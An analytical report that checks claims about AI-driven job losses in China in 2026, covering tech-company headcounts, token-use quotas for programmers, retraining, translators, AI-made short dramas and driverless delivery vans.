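The table gives year-end headcounts in thousands, from the companies' own reports, with a later figure for three of them.

| Company | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 259 | 240 | 219 | 194 | 132 (June 2026) |
| Tencent | 113 | 108 | 105 | 111 | 115 (September 2025) |
| Baidu | 45.5 | 41 | 40 | 36 | |
| JD.com | 385 | 451 | 517 | 571 | about 900 (2026) |
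| Meituan | 100 | 92 | 115 | about 110 | |

ByteDance is privately held and doesn't publish regular headcounts. The usual estimate of about 150,000 employees is too rough to show a rise or fall of a few thousand.

Tencent's workforce shrank in 2022 and 2023, during the general round of cost-cutting, and grew again as coding agents arrived. If the agents had caused a net loss of jobs there, one would expect the workforce to have shrunk during that later period.

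Baidu's headcount fell every year, by a total of 9,600 between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024, which is close to the "nearly 10,000" that the *Daily Mirror* reported. If the newspaper's figure came from this decline, the cuts it describes took three years instead of 18 months and happened before coding agents were in wide use. The Baidu row stops at 2024, so it leaves out further cuts the company made in late 2025.

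*China's job-first policy risks blunting AI gains*, a commentary on the investor site Stockopedia, gives JD.com's latest headcount as 900,000. This is probably a broader count than the earlier ones, perhaps including part-time staff, so the jump from 571,000 exaggerates the growth. But even the narrower count rose by almost half between 2021 and 2024. Most of these people work in warehouses or deliver parcels, so JD.com could dismiss all its programmers and barely change the total. Meituan's headcount, by contrast, excludes its couriers because most of them are not its employees.

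The claim about 12,000 cuts at JD.com resembles a report from April 2019, when Fortune (2019) wrote that the company was preparing to lay off as many as 12,000 people, citing an article in the American technology publication *The Information*. JD.com was losing money and wanted to reassure investors. IANS's story of July 2026 has the same number and the same wording ("planning"), so the *Daily Mirror* may have picked up seven-year-old news, though the match could also be a coincidence. In 2019 the cut would have been roughly 8% of the workforce, but 12,000 is only 1.3% of 900,000.

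### Where 130,000 could come from

The *Daily Mirror*'s own figures for single companies add up to about 66,000 for Alibaba and 10,000 for Baidu. The other 54,000 would have to come from Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan. Tencent's headcount rose by about 4,500 in the first nine months of 2025, so ByteDance and Meituan would probably have had to lose most of the 54,000, or about a fifth of their combined staff, in a year and a half. That is possible, but it would be one of the largest layoffs in the industry's history, and better sources than these would probably have reported it.

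Another possible origin of the figure is Alibaba's headcount, which fell by 130,621, from 254,941 in March 2022 to 124,320 in March 2025. Caixin Global's *China's tech giants spook a generation of workers with job cuts* (2025) reports the same decline as a drop of over 50%. Over half of the fall came in the quarter of the Sun Art sale. Somebody may have mistaken this three-year fall at one company for an 18-month total at five. This is a guess based on one matching number.

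The 130,000 figure may also include everyone who left, even people who resigned. The five companies had about 600,000 employees at the end of 2024, so 130,000 departures in 18 months would be roughly 14% of them a year. That rate wouldn't be remarkable in an industry where young people often change employers. Changes in headcount can't settle whether resignations were included, because they show only the difference between arrivals and departures.

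The 130,000 figure is not a good measure of AI layoffs, because most of the part that can be checked comes from the sale of a supermarket business. In July IANS also mentioned cuts of 30% to 50% in some divisions, "notably travel, content and e-commerce support". These cuts could well be real, but many of the jobs in those divisions are not programming jobs. One person in the same story, a 26-year-old laid off by ByteDance, had worked in content operations.

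### The average age of 27.5

In its 8 August story, IANS put the average employee's age at certain large technology companies at 27.5 and added that older people with families to support find it harder and harder to get in. The figure can't be checked because the story doesn't name the companies, but it is plausible, since most programmers in the 2024 CSDN survey were under 30.

The low average age may not be new. Around 2020, Chinese media were already quoting average employee ages of about 27 for ByteDance and for Pinduoduo, an online retailer. Both had grown quickly by hiring graduates. An average of 27.5 in 2026 would mean that the workforces of such companies were still young, or even slightly older than before, so it wouldn't show that AI had pushed anyone out.

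A low average age also fits badly with the idea that AI is replacing junior staff. If a company stops hiring graduates and nobody leaves, its average age rises by one year every year. To lower the average from 30 to 27.5 through dismissals alone, a company would have to cut a fifth of its staff, even if everyone dismissed was 40. It would then need to keep hiring young people to hold the average there. Companies may be replacing junior staff in some departments while hiring young people in others, but a single average can't show that.

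### Fifty programmers and the work of 5,000

The most extreme claim in the 8 August story is that a company with 50 programmers now has "the productivity of 5,000" because each directs hundreds of AI systems. By the staffing formula, this hundredfold gain would require AI to take over at least 99% of working time and do that work instantly.

The remaining 1% of a 40-hour week is 24 minutes. For each amount of software that used to take a week, the programmer would have 24 minutes to find out what the customer wants, settle the details with colleagues, read the agent's changes and decide whether to release them. The programmer would have to do this 100 times a week.

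The article's other claims about productivity don't agree with this one or with each other. It describes engineers finishing month-long projects in a week, or about four times as fast. At that rate, 50 programmers would do the work of about 200, and AI would still have to take over at least 75% of their time. The article also describes one AI agent replacing 100 people. If an engineer directed 200 such agents, they would replace 20,000 people, and a company with 50 engineers would replace a million, or about one in eight people in China's software industry in 2021.

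An agent can do some tasks a hundred times faster than a programmer, such as building a simple demonstration website in ten minutes instead of two days. Very few tasks in a company's software are like that, and the customer still has to want the result. Counting agents is also misleading, because 200 agents may be attempting the same problem or waiting for someone to review their work.

METR measured far smaller gains, as did Chen and Stratton. Their studies don't cover every tool available in late 2026, and the real gain at a well-organised Chinese company may be higher. But if 50 people could do the work of 5,000, Alibaba would have little reason to spend more on research and development staff.

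### Layoffs that other outlets reported

The reporting on smaller cuts is better, though it seldom includes a reason from the employer. The Daily Herald's *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption* describes what happened to Liu, a 26-year-old contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou. The company told its staff to use AI tools, including OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in 2026. In March the company quietly began letting contractors go, according to Liu, and it also reduced graduate hiring.

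Liu says people write all the steps of their job into OpenClaw, and after that "they can basically be fired". This is more useful evidence than the boss's question in Fei's case because it connects a particular tool with the work it took over. But it comes only from Liu, who doesn't know how many contractors left and didn't name the company, so there is no employer's explanation to compare it with.

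Cuts like these don't appear in the headcount tables because contractors aren't on the company's payroll. Outsourced programming work across the industry may therefore have fallen sharply even though Alibaba has grown since March 2025. The published totals refute the claim about Alibaba's 66,000 employees, but they can't show that AI has eliminated few jobs.

When reports name a company, its layoffs can usually be explained at least as well by something other than AI. Asia Times reported job cuts at Baidu and at Lenovo's server and infrastructure division, and took them as a sign that technology companies were no longer protected from China's economic slowdown. The article dates from the end of 2025, judging by its unemployment figures. Baidu had just reported a large quarterly loss and an 18% fall in online advertising revenue.

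AI may have contributed to Baidu's trouble by drawing people away from search. People who ask a chatbot instead see fewer search advertisements, which earned Baidu much of its money. If so, some of its programmers lost their jobs because AI had weakened the business, and how much of their work an agent could do hardly mattered. A worker might reasonably call that an AI layoff, but the staffing formula wouldn't predict it.

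According to the *Daily Mirror*, as relayed in July, companies announced their cuts as part of a shift to AI-driven products, but IANS doesn't quote any such announcement. Publishing one would also be risky for a Chinese employer, because the courts had rejected AI as an excuse for dismissing people and the government was asking companies to limit the effect on jobs. American companies can please investors by attributing ordinary cost cuts to AI. In China the stronger pressure is to present AI-related cuts as ordinary ones, so an employer's silence about AI isn't good evidence that AI played no part.

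According to Stockopedia, JD.com's founder, Richard Liu, boasted at a conference in 2025 that robots had replaced 90% of the humans at the company's sorting centre in Beijing. In 2026 he promised to "do everything possible to safeguard" all 900,000 employees from automation. Both statements could be sincere, because a fast-growing company can move people from an automated warehouse to other work. But JD.com's revenue per employee has fallen steadily since 2021, which will make the promise expensive to keep.

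## How programmers live with job insecurity in 2026

Many Chinese tech workers who kept their jobs spent 2026 expecting to lose them. In late May, screenshots circulated on Chinese social media claiming that Meituan would cut up to half of its product jobs by the end of June. The company quickly denied it. When a friend asked one Meituan employee whether he had survived the latest cuts, he answered, "I don't know whether it will be me next" (Chen, 2026, *For China’s tech workers, AI ‘optimisation’ sounds like ‘unemployment’*). Tech workers had long dreaded the word *youhua* ("optimisation"), their employers' euphemism for layoffs. In 2026, Chen writes, they worried less about their performance and more about whether AI could do their jobs.

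The most detailed interviews are in *AI 砍掉的第一批大厂人* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 36Kr. The article quotes about a dozen people, most of them at large internet companies. That is too few to show how common their experiences are, but the article names the employers, which most such stories don't.

Good performance offered little protection. Cang Shu, who handled almost all of his group's core projects at Meituan, was due for promotion in 2026 but lost his job in May. In the group next to his, the two people who lost their jobs had both been rated above target the year before. Some middle managers at Meituan reportedly proposed more cuts than the company had asked for, because running a smaller team that used more AI now counted as good management.

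36Kr doesn't attribute all of the departures to AI. Meituan had just fought a costly price war in food delivery, and several companies needed cash for AI investments. Many of those who left couldn't tell which reason mattered most.

### Quotas for using AI

Companies measure AI use in tokens and give staff a monthly allowance. The allowance was worth about 7,000 yuan in Tencent's model team and 8,000 yuan for product and development staff at Alibaba, according to 财经故事荟's *用了AI，大厂牛马更累更卷了* (2026), which cites a Chinese business newspaper. Alibaba's allowance is more than half of an average programmer's monthly wage in 2024. Staff first saw these allowances as a perk, but some departments turned them into a target.

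In April an Alibaba engineer topped his department's token ranking, having used 17 billion tokens in a month. His manager praised him publicly and said that the ranking would count towards appraisals and promotion. A product manager at ByteDance told 财经故事荟 that she used between 500,000 and a million tokens a day, so the engineer's daily average was more than 500 times hers. Token totals are a poor measure of output, because an agent can use a huge number of tokens repeating the same steps without finishing anything.

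The evidence for such rules varies widely. Many of the examples below come from *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (Vista氢商业, 2026), an article by a magazine's business desk. *大厂卷AI，打工人买单* (影子备忘录, 2026) describes the letter at Kunlun Tech, an internet company. The last row comes from *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (虎嗅网, 2026).

| Practice | Employer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on documents written by hand | DingTalk, Alibaba's office app | Public speech by its founder |
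| Team members with under 100 AI conversations a day "can resign" | Xiaomi's AI model team | Public remark by its head |
| Compulsory coding agents, with dismissal for the weakest 5–20% if efficiency doesn't rise by half | Kunlun Tech | Internal letter, reported second-hand |
| Token use in appraisals | Tencent's cloud division | 36Kr's interviews |
| A weekly written account of AI use | Part of Meituan | One employee |
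| Talks with staff who use too little AI | NetEase, a games company | One dismissed contractor |
| At least 80% AI-written code | Unnamed company in Shenzhen | One programmer, under a false name |
| Secret ranking of token use after a layoff | Unnamed large company | A friend of the writer |

The Shenzhen company checks the 80% quota with a program that examines code as programmers upload it. The program's developers get daily complaints from programmers who say it has mistaken their AI-written code for handwritten code. Vista氢商业 reports that people at other companies have passed off their own plans as AI-written to get them approved.

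By June some large companies had begun to retreat from these targets. *China's Big Tech Turns Cautious on Staff Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reports that one department of about 20 people used 50,000 yuan's worth of tokens in a month with no results. A Tencent insider told Liu that the company's leaders had ruled out a token leaderboard. This is consistent with 36Kr's account, because a manager can ask about low use without publishing a ranking. At another company, a supervisor now discusses results with employees once they have used half their monthly quota. Alibaba's engineer never saw a second ranking. Employees are still under pressure, but they now have to justify high AI use as well as low use.

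Programmers at small companies often get no allowance for AI tools. Vista氢商业 cites one who pays for them himself, and puts the cost of heavy DeepSeek or Kimi use at 500 to 1,000 yuan a month. That would be 3 to 7% of an average programmer's pay, even though the tools mainly benefit the employer.

### Faster tools and longer days

AI tools have not necessarily shortened the working day. According to 财经故事荟, 42% of people who often used AI at work told a survey by the consultancy BCG that it saved them at least eight hours a week, but managers then asked for faster delivery. 三联生活实验室's *最近的大厂人，恨透了AI* (2026) quotes an employee whose two-hour writing task now takes AI ten minutes to draft, but whose boss asks for three versions to compare.

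Lin Yue, a programmer at the travel company Ctrip, told 36Kr that his hours grew longer after coding tools improved. When he joined in 2025, programmers there started at 10:30 a.m., took two hours for lunch and left at 7 p.m., and the company updated its main app every two weeks. After the tools improved, the company updated the app weekly and Lin stayed until 10:30 p.m. If he still took the full lunch break, his working day grew from six and a half hours to ten.

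The extra work came from teams looking for things to do, not from a growing business. Lin says they did this because a team without projects might be the next to be cut. Product managers asked for small changes, such as new wording on a banner, and wanted to see them built before deciding whether they were worthwhile. Few of the changes helped when the company tested them on customers. This may partly explain why studies find that agents increase the amount of code much more than the number of finished projects.

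Merged roles add to programmers' workload. In May, Alibaba set up groups in which front-end, back-end and test engineers all had to become "full-stack" engineers, who do all three jobs. Meituan began merging front-end and back-end development in June. One newly converted engineer told 36Kr that she had almost no time to learn before her first project and had to do all its development and testing herself. Managers had fixed the release dates in advance, and she was still working at nine in the evening.

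The head of one Alibaba department told each team to stop non-urgent work and build an agent that would take requests directly from product managers. Programmers could then change the agent but not the code. They were in effect competing to build their own replacements, because the head had hinted that by October the better teams would take over the weaker teams' agents.

### Writing down the job for an agent

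An AI agent can do a company's routine work better with a set of written instructions, which developers call a "skill". A skill for preparing a weekly sales report might list the steps, the files to open and the mistakes to check for. In March, Meituan held a company-wide online meeting to promote the agent OpenClaw and encouraged staff to turn as much of their daily work as possible into reusable skills. This was voluntary, at least in the team of the employee who described it to 36Kr.

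Stronger claims usually lack a company name. Futurism relays interviews by *MIT Technology Review* in which Chinese workers said their bosses had told them to document their work so that AI agents could eventually automate parts of it. The Hangzhou contractor who said that people "can basically be fired" after doing this didn't name his employer either. Vista氢商业 describes an illustrator at an internet company's subsidiary who trained an AI tool to draw her characters reliably and lost her job shortly afterwards. The timing suggests that the tool replaced her but doesn't prove it.

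A free program called Colleague Skill became a symbol of this fear. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released it on 30 March. It turns a colleague's chat logs, reports and documents into a skill that imitates how that person works and writes. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that Zhou built it in under four hours and said he wanted to save people from repetitive work. The program spread largely as a meme among insecure young workers.

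At least one company has kept an AI copy of an employee who resigned. Hou (2026) reports in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that a games media firm in Shandong province did this with the employee's consent. The copy answers routine questions, tidies spreadsheets and sends calendar invitations, though a source at the firm admitted that it wasn't as clever as he was.

Such a copy can only use what the person wrote down, so the most conscientious record-keepers can be copied most accurately. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, responded with an "anti-distillation" tool that removes the useful knowledge from a skill file while making it look complete. Some workers protect themselves more simply by leaving the AI's mistakes uncorrected, which is understandable but gives their colleagues worse instructions. One of Hou's legal experts wants contracts to settle who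 owns a skill, while another suggests that workers may need a share of the profits from systems built on their knowledge.

### After dismissal

Much less is known about what happens to programmers after they leave. No published survey seems to track their next job, how long they search for it, or how much pay they lose. The evidence is mostly individual stories, and the bleakest are second-hand.

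IANS, citing the *Daily Mirror*, describes a woman with a master's degree from a leading university who had been out of work for six months and had a $2,400 mortgage. If that is her monthly payment, it comes to about 16,000 yuan, more than the average programmer's monthly pay in 2024. A programmer laid off after five years at 25,000 yuan a month would be due 125,000 yuan in severance, which would cover less than eight months of these payments and leave nothing for food. Unemployment benefit is usually lower than the local minimum wage. Because property prices have fallen, selling the flat may not pay off the loan.

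Both new and older programmers are losing their jobs, but older ones have more trouble finding another. IANS reports that people in their thirties and forties are especially vulnerable to layoffs, but Lin had worked for only a year when Ctrip let him go. He thought new recruits were an obvious choice because they were cheap to dismiss and because experienced colleagues, who knew the business, got more out of AI. Even an unlawful dismissal would have cost Ctrip only 50,000 yuan. But Lin can apply for other jobs as a recent graduate, while a 40-year-old faces the age-35 threshold everywhere. Zhou, who won his case in Hangzhou, was 35 when his company dismissed him. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) quotes Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, as saying this "could have felt like a real existential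 crisis".

The safest alternative is a state job, but few people can get one. About 3.7 million people qualified to sit the national civil service exam in late 2025, for some 38,000 posts. The government had just raised the usual age limit from 35 to 38, which helped some older programmers but also brought in more competitors. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms take people much faster, but programming experience gives them no advantage there.

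Others try to work for themselves. Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum, told the Associated Press that people who fear replacement, or have already left traditional workplaces, are often eager to try businesses built on AI. One former employee can now build an app that once needed a small team, using tools that may cost less than 1,000 yuan a month. Finding customers is difficult. Shujing He also points out that almost anyone with AI tools can now do tasks that used to require training, so a one-person software business competes with other dismissed programmers and with customers who build the app themselves. Making videos, as Fei does, is probably a more typical start than running a profitable company.

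### Why retraining never seems finished

Many programmers take courses in AI skills before or after losing a job. More than 80% of Meituan's posts for 2027 graduates ask for AI skills, and Ctrip has added AI coding to its recruitment test, according to 财经故事荟. Training at work doesn't always help. An employee of a live-streaming company told 第一财经 (*全面拥抱AI后，大厂终于给Token“算账”了*, 2026) that engineers there gave weekly AI classes, but that little of what they taught was useful in his job.

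Chuanzhi Education trains people for jobs such as building applications on large models and adapting them for customers. Yu Yang of the company told 中国新闻周刊 that 40 to 50% of those who sign up for its AI courses come from other fields. The rest are mainly software workers and computing students, who want higher pay and protection from layoffs. But if Chuanzhi's enrollment is typical, retraining also brings many newcomers into the job market that dismissed programmers are trying to re-enter.

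The content dates quickly, so the company revises its courses four times a year. Discussion on GitHub first centred on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a company's own examples. It then moved to retrieval, where a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, and later to coordinating agents and connecting them to other software. 中国新闻周刊 found that hardly any of these approaches stayed popular for more than six months. A student on a five-month course could finish just as employers were losing interest in the method taught in the first lesson. Chinese programmers call this *jixue jifei* (即学即废), or "obsolete as soon as learned".

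The fear is somewhat exaggerated, because what developers discuss online changes faster than what companies use. A bank that built a document search system in 2025 still needs someone to maintain it. Knowing how to test software, or how an insurer handles claims, stays useful much longer than knowing a particular agent tool.

Training companies profit when people believe their skills are about to expire, and a course that goes out of date within months gives former students a reason to come back. A fair test of a course would measure how many of its graduates find work, how much they earn, and how many still have the job a year later.

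### Whether Chinese workers are hostile to AI

This anxiety seems hard to reconcile with He's view that there is "far less anti-AI sentiment" in China than elsewhere. She told the Associated Press that most people seem positive, neutral or mildly interested.

International polling supports her on AI in general. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 24,000 adults in 32 countries, and 83% of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's online panel in China is more urban and better educated than the population, but so are programmers, so this is less of a problem here. However, the survey predates the spread of coding agents, and it asked about products, which programmers may like even if they resent bosses who count their tokens.

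Workplace surveys give a less cheerful picture, though the only one with a stated sample covers workers worldwide, not just in China. In that 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees, 75% of company leaders thought their firm's use of AI had been successful, but only 45% of employees agreed, according to Vista氢商业. Resentment is also easy to find among Chinese programmers. *Labor pains and AI gains not the only option* (Liu, 2026), an opinion piece in the state-run *China Daily*, quotes a remark calling AI developers "traitors to the codebase" who had killed front-end work and were now coming for the back end.

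One explanation is that fear in China often leads people to use more AI. Elowen Wu, an economics graduate, told Michigan Public that an internship at an AI start-up left her "very afraid" of how capable the tools were. She now watches or listens to something about AI every day to avoid falling behind, which a pollster might count as enthusiasm. Many Chinese adults have also seen incomes rise alongside new technology for most of their lives, which gives them more reason for optimism than Americans or Europeans have had.

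Workers in China have few ways to oppose AI collectively. The only legal unions belong to a national federation under the Communist Party, the constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982, and street protests need police permission. American screenwriters struck over AI in 2023 and won limits on its use, whereas Chinese programmers who objected to the 996 work schedule in 2019 had to do so through an anonymous web page on a foreign-owned site. The lack of an organised movement against AI is therefore weak evidence that workers don't mind it.

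These limits probably explain the lack of protest better than they explain the polls. Few respondents would have a reason to hide their opinion on whether AI products are useful, because the question isn't politically sensitive. A question about whether employers should be free to replace staff with AI would be more relevant to the dispute, but also more awkward to answer honestly when the government wants companies to adopt AI quickly.

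## Translation, short drama and delivery work in 2026

Few of the translators, short-drama workers and food couriers in the Associated Press story have a job that a company can formally cut. Agencies usually pay freelance translators by the word, film crews hire actors by the day, and platforms pay riders by the order. When AI takes over some of the work, these workers get lower rates or fewer days, and those losses don't appear in headcounts or court files.

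### Translators who correct the machine

Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in the southwestern city of Chengdu, has been helping to train an AI model to translate. He told the Associated Press that this had brought him more work, at least temporarily, but that pay in the trade was less than half what it had been years ago. A company training such a model needs translators to write good examples and correct bad output, but it needs fewer of them once the model is good enough, so the extra work is unlikely to last.

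He doesn't say whether he means the rate per word or a translator's yearly income, or which year he is comparing with. The starting year matters because machine translation improved greatly around 2016, well before ChatGPT, and some agencies were already paying less by then.

Rates fall because the job has changed from translating to correcting. An agency runs a document through translation software and sends the translator the original and the draft side by side. The translator fixes wrong terms, missing words and sentences that read well but don't match the original's meaning. Agencies call this post-editing and pay less for it than for a full translation.

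Suppose an agency used to pay 150 yuan per thousand characters, and a translator who managed 3,000 characters a day earned 450 yuan. If the agency now pays 60 yuan per thousand for correcting a machine draft, the translator has to correct 7,500 characters a day to earn the same. At 6,000 a day, the translator does twice the old volume for 360 yuan, a fifth less than before. Unless clients order twice as much translation, other translators also lose work. Translators can only speed up so much, because finding mistakes in a fluent draft requires reading it closely against the original.

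For short dramas sold abroad, AI can translate the subtitles, match the voices and combine sound and picture in six to seven hours, according to a producer quoted in 虎嗅网's *AI短剧产能激增但回本率不足1.3%* (2026). The article puts the cost at 300 to 500 yuan per series, over 80% less than human work. This takes work from dubbing actors as well as translators, though some of these series would never have had a foreign version at the old price. One AI video producer also warned that selling abroad takes more than one-click translation, because European and American viewers increasingly expect stories adapted to their own culture. That leaves some work for people who know both cultures, but probably much less than translating every line provided.

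The number of people affected is hard to estimate. The Translators Association of China counted about 6.8 million people working in translation in 2024 and put the industry's output at about 71 billion yuan. That is little more than 10,000 yuan a year each, so most of them must earn most of their income elsewhere. For people like Du, a fall in rates means a smaller second income. Full-time freelancers are worse off, and they have no claim to severance when an agency stops sending them work.

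The Associated Press adds that foreign-language degrees have become less popular as AI translation has spread, but gives no figures. The decline began before ChatGPT. Press counts based on the education ministry's yearly lists suggest that around a hundred universities closed a foreign-language programme between 2018 and 2022. Nearly a thousand universities taught English as a major, and many of their graduates were already struggling to find work that used it. AI has probably sped up the decline, partly because applicants choose a degree by guessing what jobs will exist in four years. Falling demand for language degrees is therefore better evidence of families' expectations than of job losses among translators.

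### How AI took over short drama

Short dramas are series for phones, usually filmed vertically, with dozens of episodes of a minute or two each. They earned 50.4 billion yuan in 2024, more than China's cinemas did, according to Yicai's *China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI*. Much of the filming took place in Hengdian, a town of film sets in Zhejiang province, and in the cities of Zhengzhou and Xi'an.

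ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0, a video-generation model, in February 2026. By March, an AI series took less than five days to make and cost about a tenth as much as a live-action one, which usually took 15 to 30 days, according to Caixin's *China's Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026). Studios feed the script and pictures of the characters into a model, which generates each shot, and an editor joins the shots. The same instructions can produce different pictures each time, so staff generate a shot repeatedly until they get a usable one, a process they call "drawing cards".

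About 122,000 of the roughly 128,000 short dramas released in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-made, according to *AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款* (乐, 吕 and 陈, 2026). Many of the AI-made dramas were animated, so not all of them replaced live-action productions.

### What fell by 75%

The Associated Press reports, citing Chinese media, that the number of live-action series fell by about 75% in the first quarter from a year earlier. Other reports give the same percentage for different measures. 闪电新闻's *一季度AI短剧占比超95%* (2026) says that the number of live-action productions starting to film fell by 75%. KOCPC, a technology site, applies the figure only to productions starting in Hengdian.

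The release figures make a 75% nationwide fall in filming doubtful. Studios released 1,934 live-action series in a month at the start of the year and 1,629 in June, a fall of 16%, according to 乐 and colleagues. A live-action series takes a month or less to make, so a 75% drop in filming in the first quarter should have led to far fewer releases by June. Studios may have had a stock of finished series, and some of the yearly decline could have come before January. Still, the narrowest version of the claim, about Hengdian, seems most likely to be correct.

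In Hengdian, 4,016 short-drama crews started filming in 2025, up 237% from the year before, according to 央广网's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026). That implies about 1,190 in 2024. A quarter of the 2025 pace would be about 1,000 a year, so the town has lost roughly what it gained in the boom. That still leaves less work for people who moved there in 2025 because it was plentiful.

The fall also had causes other than AI. Subsidies for live-action series ended in February 2026, the same month Seedance 2.0 came out, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). Cinema income also fell by more than 10 billion yuan from the year before, which made investors in larger productions cautious and left film actors short of work too. The end of subsidies is partly connected to AI, since a platform has less reason to subsidise filming once it can get a series for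 a tenth of the price.

### Actors and crews with less work

Day rates for actors with small speaking parts in Hengdian fell from as much as 600 yuan to 300, according to 央广网. Many instead queued for interviews to play costumed characters for tourists. One extra told 闪电新闻 that they had found only four crews in three days, while around ten thousand people waited for work. In Zhengzhou, AI has reduced the number of shoots and the work for specialised crew, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*.

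Some companies now buy the permanent right to use an actor's face for between 100 and 1,500 yuan. The top price equals five days' pay at 300 yuan a day. The actor Qi Zijiao considered licensing her likeness to an AI company but declined. She told 乐 and colleagues that many of the contracts amounted to buying an actor's likeness outright, which could affect the actor's later on-camera work. Another actor, Chen Yuxi, said that less famous performers get few such offers because a well-known face helps sell the series.

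Hengdian had begun to recover by June, according to an actor interviewed by 央广网. Several companies had found that AI characters looked stiff in emotional scenes and that repeated attempts became expensive. One company in Hangzhou still employs real actors, but not people to build sets. It films for five or six days and then spends 15 to 30 days on AI effects, which saves nearly 60% of its effects and location costs.

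Viewers also preferred live-action series at first. During the Spring Festival holiday in February, there were about fifty times as many new AI series as live-action ones, but the live-action series drew 25 times as many views in total. The average live-action series therefore drew about 1,250 times as many views as the average AI one. The gap narrowed quickly among the most popular titles. The top ten series on the chart of Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, were all live-action on 19 March, but only four were by 20 July. The June recovery may not last if live-action series keep losing places on the chart.

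### One producer's sums

Hong Ping, a pseudonym, worked in film and television for more than ten years and now runs an AI drama company. He told 中国新闻周刊 that a writer used to earn 50,000 yuan for a live-action short drama with a budget of 500,000 yuan, but earns 5,000 yuan for an AI series that costs 50,000 yuan. The writer's share is 10% in both cases, but the fee has fallen by 90%.

In theory, producers could spend the same total on ten AI series and pay writers as much as before, but each writer would have to work far faster. Hong compares the job to an assembly line. Cheap scripts are also easy to copy. When a story succeeds, several companies often release versions of it with different names and a few changed subplots.

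Most of the other jobs disappear. An AI series needs a director, a writer, an editor and someone to generate the pictures, though some companies have one person do the last two jobs. If four people work for five days, the series provides 20 days of work. A costume drama that 央广网 visited in Hengdian had a cast and crew of nearly a hundred, so a six-day shoot would provide almost 600 days of work, about as much as 30 AI series.

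Studios have made far more than thirty AI series for every live-action one they might have dropped. At 20 days each, the first quarter's 122,000 AI series would take about 2.4 million days of work, or roughly 40,000 full-time jobs. The real number is probably lower, because one person can make a simple animated series in less time. But total employment in short drama quite possibly hasn't fallen much, even though actors, make-up artists and camera crews have lost a great deal of work. The new jobs go to people who can write and use the software, and an actor in Hengdian can't easily switch to them.

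Those new jobs don't look secure either. According to the research company DataEye, more than 221,900 new AI series appeared in the first half of 2026, and 1,055 of them, fewer than one in 200, passed 100 million views. 中国新闻周刊 says the figures cover all platforms, while 虎嗅网 says they cover only Douyin, so the true total may be higher.

A series can make money without reaching 100 million views. 虎嗅网 puts the break-even point at 50 million, which fewer than 1.3% of the new series reached. That threshold may be too high for the cheapest series. One AI series in the same article earned 1.7 million yuan from 370 million views, or about 46 yuan per 10,000 views. At that rate, a series that cost 50,000 yuan to make would need about 11 million views to recover its costs, before any advertising. Only 5.8% of the new series passed 10 million. By either threshold, at least nine in ten fail to break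 even, and a studio that keeps losing money will stop hiring writers and editors whether or not AI improves further.

### Driverless vans, food robots and sorting machines

Reports about delivery often put several kinds of machine together. They do different work, and the numbers in use vary enormously.

| Machine | Number in use | Work it takes over | Evidence of job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless delivery vans | About 55,000 in the first half of 2026 | Driving goods between depots, shops and local stations | Estimated savings in wages |
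| Food-delivery robots | No reliable national count | Carrying meals over short distances | Predictions |
| Humanoid sorting robots | Small-scale use | Sorting parcels in postal centres | None published |

The vans, which are box-shaped and have no cab, are the most advanced. Their number grew from just over 10,000 in 2024 to 47,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to 证券时报's *中交协：中国无人配送车保有量一年翻三倍，九识市占率超53%*. Zelos and Neolix had supplied nearly 90% of them.

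The *Economic Daily* (经济日报) reports in *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* (2026) that a courier in one of the biggest cities costs 7,000 to 9,000 yuan a month, while a driverless van costs about 2,500 yuan a month when the expense is spread over three years. It adds that about 60% of the 55,000 vans replace human work in the last stage of delivery, saving more than 2 billion yuan a year in labour costs.

That comes to about 5,000 yuan a month for each of the 33,000 vans, which is almost exactly the difference in cost between a courier and a van, so the estimate seems to be based on every van replacing one courier. But vans can't deliver to the door. They usually take parcels to a local station, where a person collects them and finishes the delivery. A company may also use the time saved to handle more parcels with the same staff, so 33,000 is a rough upper guess at the number of jobs replaced, not a count of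 people who lost them. China had more than four million parcel couriers by about 2020, so even 33,000 would be less than 1% of them. A Zelos executive also says the company's vans account for under 1% of all city delivery.

Couriers who take parcels to the customer account for more of the delivery cost than van drivers do. Driverless vans cost 0.4 to 0.5 yuan per kilometre, against 2 to 3 yuan for an ordinary van, according to *新石器VS九识，谁能赢下无人车下半场？* (何, 2026). If a van carries 400 parcels on a 30-kilometre round, the driverless one costs 3 or 4 fen per parcel (a fen is a hundredth of a yuan) and the ordinary one 15 to 23 fen. Removing the driver therefore saves less than 20 fen per parcel, while a courier typically earns around one yuan for taking it to the customer.

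Some prices are also too low to last. In Qingdao, Neolix offered trips of up to 30 kilometres for 9.9 yuan, though by 何's figures a trip of that length costs the company 12 to 15 yuan. Zelos has withdrawn its cheapest model, which sold for 19,800 yuan, after the AI boom pushed up chip and memory prices. The hardware cost per van had risen by more than 10,000 yuan.

Larger driverless trucks may fill vacancies instead of taking jobs. 每日经济新闻's *无人轻卡风口起* (2026) reports that the number of truck drivers in China fell by about 3.8 million between 2019 and July 2025, and that fewer than one in ten are under 40. An executive at a self-driving company told the newspaper that light-truck drivers aren't scarce, but that few want to work between two and four in the morning. Driverless trucks could take over this shift while displacing few drivers who want it, but they could later take daytime work too,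 since they don't need to rest.

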